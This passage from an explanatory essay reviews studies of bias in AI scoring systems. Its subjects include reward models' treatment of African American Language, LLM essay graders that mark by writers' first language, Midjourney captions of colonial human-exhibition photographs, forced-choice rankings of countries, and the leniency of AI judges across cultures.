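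The split in the table's third row makes it hard to conclude that reward models penalise the dialect itself. Speakers had rated the computer's respelled sentences only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so odd spelling may explain some of the low scores. The human texts are natural, but they came without a question, and reward models are trained to score answers to questions.

A later study, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), found a weaker and less regular pattern. Yang gave ten reward models reasoning problems in both varieties, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight models showed a significant preference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, the models gave higher scores when algorithm problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in African American Language, though all the differences were small. Yang changed only the question, whereas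 Mire and colleagues also changed the answers, so Yang's results don't contradict their finding that reward models favour replies in standard English.

Yang also found that language models solved fewer problems written in African American Language. Their accuracy fell by about 3 points, compared with about 1 point or less when Yang filled the standard version with typing errors or translated it into another language. Unfamiliar spelling alone therefore does not explain the drop. A likely cause is the scarcity of training text in African American Language, which filters make worse, but Yang trained no models, so could not show at which stage the gap arises.

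### Marking essays by machine

The grader is the only one of these scorers that gives a mark to a person. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used the same 12,100 TOEFL essays that Gururangan and colleagues had put through the GPT-3 filter, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 first languages. Gayed trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 480 other essays with human marks, then had it mark the TOEFL essays from 0 to 5. The public collection records only whether human examiners placed an essay in a low, medium or high band, so Gayed converted the model's marks to the same bands.

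The model agreed with the examiners on 78 per cent of the essays and was off by two bands on only two of them. Its accuracy was nearly the same for all eight topics, including the advertisements and the tour guides, which the GPT-3 filter scored 69 points apart. A system trained on examiners' marks can evidently measure something close to what examiners look for.

Even within each band, writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish got higher marks than those whose first language was Japanese, Korean or Chinese. The difference was 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high. The last column of the table shows how far each group's marks were from the average essay in the same band, in standard deviations.

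| First language | Essays that examiners rated high | Share of those that the model also rated high | Model's marks compared with the band average |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | 86% | +0.55 |
| French | 42% | 79% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 58% | 80% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 42% | 75% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | 74% | −0.01 |
| Italian | 28% | 71% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | 69% | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 25% | 58% | −0.23 |
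| Arabic | 18% | 59% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | 52% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 23% | 58% | −0.34 |

When the model marked essays that examiners had rated high, a Japanese writer had almost an even chance of dropping a band, while a German writer had about a one in seven chance. Hindi speakers did better than Spanish and Italian speakers, however, so the order is not simply European first.

Gayed offers two explanations. The bands are wide, and German writers in the high band may cluster near 5 while Japanese writers cluster near 4, in which case the model's scores would reflect a real difference. Or the scores may be influenced by habits that carry over from a first language, such as how writers organise an argument or which mistakes they make, beyond what the TOEFL rubric asks for.

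The table gives some support to a real difference in quality. Groups with more essays in the high band mostly got higher marks within each band too, as one would expect if their essays were better throughout. But the same pattern would appear if the model had learned to recognise German-sounding English and gave each writer credit for how well such writers usually do, which would be unfair to an excellent Japanese writer. Examiners could settle which explanation is right by re-marking a sample of the essays to the half-point, without knowing the writers' first languages.

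Gayed cites an earlier study in which Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) trained GPT-3.5 to mark TOEFL essays. It gave all four groups higher marks than the examiners did, and the difference was largest for Germans. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested a model that marked essays from instructions alone. Its marks were closer to human ones when it correctly guessed whether a student was a native speaker. Among those correct guesses, though, its errors were larger for non-native writers. This is consistent with a grader reacting to signs of who wrote an essay, but the essays most clearly written by learners may also be the hardest to mark.

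All these comparisons treat human marks as correct. Examiners may prefer essays organised in the way English-speaking schools teach, and a machine that agreed with them perfectly would then favour the same essays. The essays came from people learning English as a foreign language, so the comparisons also cannot show how a machine would mark a native speaker who writes in African American Language.

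### When standard English is a fair target

There is a good case for rewarding standard academic prose. Universities, courts and employers use it, and a pupil who masters it has more choices. Textbooks are better sources of chemistry than chat forums. Penedo and colleagues found that a small model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37 per cent on MMLU, against 33 per cent for one trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 per cent. Exam questions favour a model trained on textbooks, but many users want help with the knowledge that exams test.

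Many users may also prefer a chatbot that replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used their variety as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A company that copied their way of speaking could easily seem to mock them. The reward models' preference for standard replies may therefore do little harm and could even match what these users want.

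This defence applies to what a model writes, not to what it has to understand. The pupil can reasonably expect a correct answer however she phrases the question, and her grammar should not change how the model treats a request for someone's PIN. A model learns to read as well as write from its training text, so a filter that removes informal English to improve the model's prose also makes it worse at understanding people who write informally.

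For essays, the defence holds when the test is meant to measure standard written English, the writers know this, and the mark is reported as a measure of that skill. TOEFL meets these conditions. An examiner who takes off marks for missing verbs is then measuring the intended skill. The defence does not justify giving a Japanese writer a lower mark than a German whose essay is equally good. It also fails if a school records the pupil's mark as a measure of her reasoning, which would repeat Yerkes's mistake. Her story is as clear as its standard version. If her teacher had asked for a personal story in her own voice, "be up at five" would be a reason to give marks.

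### Attempts at repair

Some developers have replaced the vague idea of quality with narrower criteria. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that language models gave inconsistent labels when asked about a document's overall quality, so the team trained separate classifiers for educational, scientific and toxic content. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes an English-language filter, MetaRater, that scores professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness separately. Separate scores let a developer keep a page that is well reasoned but informal, though a high weight on professionalism would again favour formal writing.

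Keeping more dialect text is difficult. In one widely used collection, Deas and colleagues' readers judged that 51 per cent of the texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12 per cent of the texts that the software detected there overlapped with hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot. Transcripts of ordinary conversation would be better, and most of the filters scored them above lyrics and tweets, but few exist online. Deas and colleagues want speakers to help choose the sources, partly because collecting people's conversations without their consent would invade their privacy. They did not train a model on such data to measure the benefit.

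Technical changes have had little success so far. Before processing text, most language models split it into chunks that suit common spellings, so "building" may be one chunk and "buildin'" three. Yang made nine models read single characters instead. The gap in accuracy between the two varieties narrowed for four models and widened for five, with no significant change overall. Yang also compared two versions of one developer's reward model, one built on Llama 8B before it was trained to follow instructions and the other built on it afterwards. The average preference switched from standard English to African American Language, so the extra training reversed the bias without removing it.

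Gayed's results suggest that an essay grader's low marks for some groups would not be fixed just by training it on more of their essays. The training set contained 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model marked Korean speakers below the band average and Spanish speakers above it. Chinese speakers supplied the most essays, 83, and still got low marks. Until someone finds the cause, a university that uses such a grader could publish how often it agrees with examiners for each first language, and have a person mark any essay that scores close to the pass mark.

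## How AI models themselves describe and rank peoples

An essay grader such as Gayed's learns from marked essays, but the language model underneath it has already learned from a vast collection of older text, including a century and a half of writing about "savage" and "civilised" peoples. A link in that text between a people and ignorance could affect the grader's scores. Researchers have looked for such links by having models describe photographs and by making them choose between countries.

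### Captions for photographs of human exhibitions

Midjourney, best known for generating pictures from text, can also describe a picture in words. In July 2024 Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, a team of social scientists and a computer scientist, tried this function on photographs of human exhibitions (*‘We can see a savage’*, 2025). They searched Google Images and Pinterest for photographs that already circulate widely, because Midjourney's model had probably been trained on them. They tried 134, and Midjourney's moderation filters rejected 34. Sixty of the remaining 100 show people from Africa, and nearly all date from the 1880s to the 1930s.

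Midjourney gives a different caption each time, so the team collected 20 for each photograph. Alenichev then marked every word or phrase that fitted one of five kinds of harm, which the team had drawn from scholarship on colonialism. The team kept generating captions until no new themes appeared, and ended with 3,839. The rates in the table come from the first 2,000.

| Kind of harm | What counted | Captions | Share |
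|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | Naming the wrong people, calling their clothes rags, describing a forced display as a wedding or a dance | 1,090 | 54.5% |
| Essentialism | Broad labels such as "tribal" or "traditional"; stereotyped objects that are not in the picture | 832 | 41.6% |
| Othering | Describing people as primitive, exotic, violent or dirty | 568 | 28.4% |
| Infantilisation | Calling adults children, or implying that they were happily playing | 535 | 26.8% |
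| Dehumanisation | Describing people as animals, half-animals, monsters or objects | 221 | 11.1% |

About one caption in ten (202) contained at least three of the five. Some came close to what the organisers and newspapers had told the public.

| Photograph | How people at the time presented it | Words from Midjourney's captions |
|---|---|---|
| Kawésqar people from southern Chile, Paris, 1881 | "The Savages from the Land of Fire", supposedly cannibals | "Cavemen", "barbarians" |
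| Six Congolese aged 18 to 31, London, 1905 | Colonial writers compared "pygmies" to European children in height and mind | "Children"; the hunter who had brought them was their "teacher" |
| Ota Benga, St. Louis, 1904 | A cannibal, on the evidence of his filed teeth | "Very feral African boy" with "fangs" |
| A Congolese man caged with a monkey, United States, about 1900 | "Half man-half ape" | A chimpanzee |

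Other captions left out what had happened. One photograph shows a white crowd feeding a Congolese girl over a fence in Brussels in 1958, at the exhibit that its residents closed in protest, and a caption presented it as a scene of inclusivity. Another shows men in an archery contest at the Anthropology Days in St. Louis, but Midjourney's caption describes one of them as holding up planks "to make an altar to worship".

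Midjourney's descriptions do resemble the old ones, but the rates need careful reading because seventeen of the photographs had legible writing on them, which Midjourney tried to read. Alenichev and colleagues call one case remarkably similar, a picture of people from Cape Lopez in Gabon on show in Buffalo in 1901. In that case Midjourney apparently drew on the original caption, so the old words may have come from the postcard and not from anything the model had learned.

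The categories are also broad. The word "African" can count as essentialism, and a caption reading "two women walking" would count as erasure if the women were performing a ceremony, even though nobody could tell that from the picture alone. Midjourney also captioned Ludwig Heck, the director of the Berlin Zoo, as the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. Part of the 54.5 per cent therefore reflects generally poor captioning. Poor captioning is a weaker explanation for the one caption in nine that described people as animals, monsters or things.

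The team could have separated the two by captioning photographs of Europeans from the same years, such as Alpine villagers in festival dress, but did not. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as othering or infantilisation is partly subjective, and the counts come from one person's coding under a scheme the others had agreed. They tested only one product, in a version that Midjourney has since replaced. Some captions contained fragments such as "in the style of", which come from users' requests for pictures, so "warrior" and "exotic" may come as much from fantasy art as from colonial postcards. The paper also gets some history wrong, placing Ota Benga's cage in St. Louis instead of the Bronx and dating the 1893 Chicago fair to 1883.

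### Twenty million forced choices

In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham made a model rank people, whereas a caption only describes them. Between March and May 2025 they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" By default, ChatGPT tends to answer such questions with a list of considerations, so they added an instruction to reply with one name only: "You have to pick one."

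They asked each question twice for every pair of countries, once in each order, because the model sometimes favoured whichever came first. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model rejected it both times. A split result or a refusal scored nothing. Each of the 197 countries had 196 opponents, so scores could run from −196 to 196, and one question took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries. They did the same for American and Brazilian states, for cities in the United States and Britain, and for neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. In total, each question took 65,328 queries, and all 311 questions took 20.3 million.

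When asked which country has smarter people, GPT-4o-mini put every high-income country in the top group, along with China and India. Most African countries fell in the lowest group, and Chad came last. Within Brazil, the model ranked the richer south-eastern states high and the northern states, where most people are Black, Indigenous or of mixed ancestry, low. In all three cities tested, it rated people as more beautiful in neighbourhoods with more white or wealthy residents.

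This ranking is much closer to the scale of civilisation than anything in the cultural benchmarks, because the model ranked the people themselves. Its order differs from the Victorian one, since Tylor would not have put India level with England. The model gave no cause for the differences, so it did not claim that they were inborn, though a reader who believes they are could easily read that into the ranking.

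Kerche and colleagues explain the maps by five overlapping biases.

| Bias | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Text that is easy to collect, mostly in English and from rich countries, dominates the training data | France first for bread; sub-Saharan Africa near the bottom despite its own baking traditions |
| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together | The map of "smarter" countries |
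| Averaging | Many sources shrink to one popular image, or a few famous names stand for a country | Iran first for poetry |
| Trope | Stereotypes that sound harmless get past safety training | Costa Rica first for "vibes" |
| Proxy | Things that people can count replace qualities that they cannot | "Entrepreneurial spirit" follows the amount of venture capital |

They describe this list as an interpretation, because they could not see the training data and did not calculate how closely the maps follow income or any other statistic. Several of the five would explain the "smarter" map equally well, but which one is correct affects what a developer can do. If the order comes from tables of national IQ such as Lynn's, which AI search tools have repeated, a developer could remove the tables from the training text. That would not be possible if the order comes from how often writers anywhere pair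 "Singapore" with "clever", since no particular text would be the source.

The method shows the order of the countries but exaggerates the distance between them. Kerche and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0.1. At 0.1, a model that leans 60 to 40 towards one of two answers gives it about 98 per cent of the time, so a slight lean looks almost like a certainty. The choices were also inconsistent, as the model could pick A over B and B over C, then C over A. Adding up the wins hides these inconsistencies and produces a neat list from 196 downwards.

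The University of Oxford's press release, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, goes further than the study's evidence. The study measured bias only in ChatGPT's answers. To show that the model amplifies a bias, researchers would also have to measure the same bias in its training text and find it weaker there.

### An earlier test of intelligence ratings

Two years earlier, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) found much the same thing in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* by asking models for ratings instead of choices. They gave five models a place's coordinates, its address and a list of nearby places, and asked for a rating from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to everywhere else that people live. They first tested the models on topics with known answers, such as rainfall and infant mortality, and the models did well. Then they asked the models to rate the residents'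 average likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic.

The researchers compared the ratings with infant survival, a rough guide to living conditions. As a control, they asked the models about things that should not vary by place, such as body temperature, and the models' ratings showed little agreement. On intelligence and the other sensitive topics, the models agreed in rating much of Africa and South Asia low and North America and Europe high.

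To compare the models, Manvi and colleagues multiplied three numbers:

bias = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from the model's own mean, and *a* is the share of questions it answered. A model that gave every place 5.0, or always refused, would score zero.

| Model | Correlation of intelligence ratings with infant survival | Bias score for intelligence |
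|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.01 |

A user who asked GPT-4 Turbo for a rating would have seen little or no bias. But OpenAI's interface also let the researchers see the probability of each possible answer, and when they averaged over these probabilities, the model's correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.59. Whatever had made the model cautious had hidden a ranking without removing it. The differences involved could be tiny, but a method that magnifies small differences, such as forced choice, would reveal the ranking again.

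### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI rejected the conclusions of the silicon gaze study. In Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries*, a spokesperson said that the study's forced choices and older models do not show how people typically use ChatGPT or how it behaves now. The spokesperson also said that the company designs ChatGPT to avoid endorsing stereotypes.

The objection to forced-choice questions is fair for conversation. Someone who asks ChatGPT which country is best gets several criteria and some examples, though in the reply that Kerche and colleagues reproduce, the examples are all rich countries and mostly Western. They also found that GPT-4o-mini refused or contradicted itself most often on the most insulting questions, such as those about stupidity and ugliness, which suggests that safety training has some effect. However, developers who build products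 on a model often require a one-word answer. A program that sorts job applications needs a yes or a no, and a grader has to give a mark, so forced choice is a fairly realistic test for graders.

The point about older models is also fair, since GPT-4o-mini was not OpenAI's best model even when the researchers used it. They compared it with the larger GPT-4o and found that only 3 per cent of the answers differed, but that comparison used only one question, about which countries are friendlier to LGBTQ+ people. Published rankings exist for that, and two models could agree on it while disagreeing about who is smarter. OpenAI included no results for its newer models in the statement, so outside tests are needed to show whether they behave differently.

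### Tests of newer models

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated part of the study on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the French Mistral Small 4 and the Chinese Qwen3. They used 15 countries and let each model reason briefly before it chose. They also varied the task, asking the model to choose a country for a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or to answer the bare question as in the original study.

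On the four subjective questions, which asked about vibes, beauty, coolness and interesting culture, Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. All five models moved towards the South when writing a video script and towards the North when answering the bare question. On the subjective questions, the gap between the average ranks of North and South changed by 1.9 places out of 15 from one task to another. This supports OpenAI's complaint that bare questions give a one-sided picture, and it counts against the claim by Kerche and colleagues that the bias they found is intrinsic to generative AI. But the team did not ask who is smarter, and none of the five models was OpenAI's.

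*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (July 2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate 34 regional identities on warmth and competence. Qwen3.7-Plus's ratings for intelligence differed by as much as 1.5 points between regions.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* asks GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 forced-choice questions about pairs of countries. The models choose which country's growing influence they would welcome more, and which country they trust more to be a force for good. These questions are about states, and a model could distrust a government without rating its citizens as stupid. The dashboard also leaves refusals out of its count, so a model that usually declines looks as opinionated as one that always answers.

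### Results that favour poorer countries

Researchers have found that GPT-4o ranks peoples in almost the exact reverse order of the old scale. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or another, and used the choices to work out how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. A blogger who writes as Arctotherium used a similar method and produced a longer ranking, in which Nigerians come first, valued at roughly 20 times as much as Americans, and Britons and Americans come last.

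These figures are as unstable as the maps. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task typically shifted such exchange rates by a factor of about 2.5. Models from one family ranked African countries lowest for intelligence and highest for whose lives to save, within a few months of each other. A model may therefore not have a single ranking of peoples that it applies to every question.

In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) gave models a more realistic choice. Each model played a professor whom two people, one in the Global North and one in the Global South, had asked for an article, a dataset or a CV. In a pilot with single requests, every model had approved every one, so the professor could grant only one of the two. The researchers paired 32 northern countries with 80 southern ones, presented each pair in both orders, and sent 307,200 prompts.

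| Model | How often it chose the requester from the Global South |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% |

The three large models chose people from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda in nearly every pairing. They far less often chose people from Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which the study also counts as Global South. When two countries had the same average income, their preference for the South was weak or absent, so these models were mostly responding to poverty. The two small models favoured the North regardless of income. Claude declined to choose in about 3 per cent of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discrimination.

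In the earlier experiment that prompted this one, real professors were less likely to send an article to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German names. The large models did the opposite. But favouring people because they are in need is different from thinking well of them. The drafters of Article 22 also said that they wanted to help the peoples they ranked low. A model could send the article to Rwanda because it associates Rwanda with poor libraries, and still rate the other country's researchers higher when asked.

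*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much to pay someone for a 60-minute delay to an appointment, changing only the person's country. Across 193 countries, the models always recommended the most for Europeans and usually the least for Africans. Wages differ in the same direction, so a company could defend these gaps as compensation for lost earnings. That would not justify the amounts for Asia and South America, where the models recommended less than national income would suggest.

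### When a model is the judge

None of this shows that a model with such associations gives biased marks. *BiasScope* (2026), a program that searches for biases in AI judges, starts with a list of possible biases to check, including "cultural bias", which it describes as a tendency to favour answers that fit Western values. Experiments on graders and culture have given a less expected result.

In the most direct study, *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, rate 626 pictures from 1 to 5. Half the pictures showed American food, clothes and buildings, and half showed equivalents from mainland China. Five raters for the United States and five for China scored the same pictures. Raters mostly agreed within each group but not across the two groups. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low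 quality, while in mainland China convenience stores are a source of fresh, reliable meals.

On average, the American raters scored American pictures 2.2 points higher than Chinese ones, and the Chinese raters scored Chinese pictures 0.85 points higher than American ones. The models scored the American pictures only 0.16 points higher, a smaller gap than either group of people showed. Their scores for the Chinese pictures were closer to the Chinese raters' (off by 0.94 points on average) than to the Americans' (1.83).

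The researchers trace this mainly to leniency, as the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2. Suppose American raters give a meal 1 and Chinese raters give it 4. A judge that never scores below 3 will be at least two points from the Americans and may be only one from the Chinese, even without any knowledge of Chinese food. Because the Americans had given many of the Chinese pictures low scores, a lenient judge's scores were closer to those of the Chinese raters. They would be closer to the Americans' scores for pictures that Chinese raters disliked and Americans enjoyed.

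Leniency did not explain everything. When prompted to rate as an American would, five of the six models still stayed closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese pictures. Showing the models sample ratings first made them give top marks more often, but not low marks. Models from Chinese companies were closer to the Chinese raters than American models were, but only by about a tenth of a point. The study used ten raters, all familiar with both cultures, and computer-generated pictures chosen partly because people would disagree about them, so it cannot show which culture AI judges favour in general. Lee and colleagues recommend that test designers report a judge's agreement with each group separately, because a single figure for "agreement with humans" does not show which humans the judge agrees with.

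*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested seven models on the culture of the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator both scored 1,238 of the answers, and Gemini's average was higher on every measure. The gap was smallest for the quality of the language, which a model can judge without knowing the customs. A developer who relied on Gemini's marks would overestimate the models' knowledge of Igbo culture and see less reason to improve them. OpenAI also uses a model to grade IndQA, but Indian experts wrote the criteria, so the marks should depend less on the grader's own knowledge.

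AI judges may also have trouble telling good answers from bad in languages with little training text. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether they notice cultural errors in long answers, cites earlier work in which judges often gave middling scores in such languages. If a judge gives every Yoruba answer a 3, the best Yoruba model scores no higher than the worst. Yoruba speakers then lose the information they need to choose a model, even though nobody has ranked them low.

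A grader's marks might also change when a country is named, and two studies have tested this. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) had models estimate how hard the questions in a Brazilian national exam are, and found that adding one word for a country shifted the estimates slightly but systematically, in a direction that depended on the model and the subject. This matters for methods like that of Romero and colleagues, who used such estimates to set the levels of their scales. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 score pairs of answers about international conflicts for bias. The scores barely changed when the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge, and a second judge from another company ranked the models in the same way. That is reassuring for political answers, where a judge looks for unequal treatment of two sides, but it may not apply to questions about marriage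 or the care of parents, where a judge would have to decide which way of living makes for better advice.

Researchers often use an AI judge for such questions without testing it for the bias they are looking for. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) collected 840 pieces of advice on personal dilemmas from three leading models and had a model score how individualist each one was. Compared with the World Values Survey, the advice was too individualist in most of the ten countries, most of all in Nigeria, and too traditional in Japan. If the judge was biased toward individualism, it may have scored some individualist advice as neutral, and the true gap would be larger. It could as easily have erred the other way. Kasat and colleagues had the same problem with their graders.

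No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a model that ranks a people low also gives lower marks to moral or cultural answers from that people. Researchers could easily run one using answers to a dilemma such as Daniel's choice between his son's school fees and his nephew's. The grader would mark each answer three times, once labelled as a Kenyan's, once as a Norwegian's, and once with no nationality given. Kenyan and Norwegian raters would mark the same answers without labels. If the grader's marks changed with the label, it would be marking the author as well as the answer. If they stayed the same but were consistently further from the Kenyan raters' marks than from the Norwegians', the grader would be favouring one way of reasoning whoever used it, and hiding the author's nationality would not correct this.
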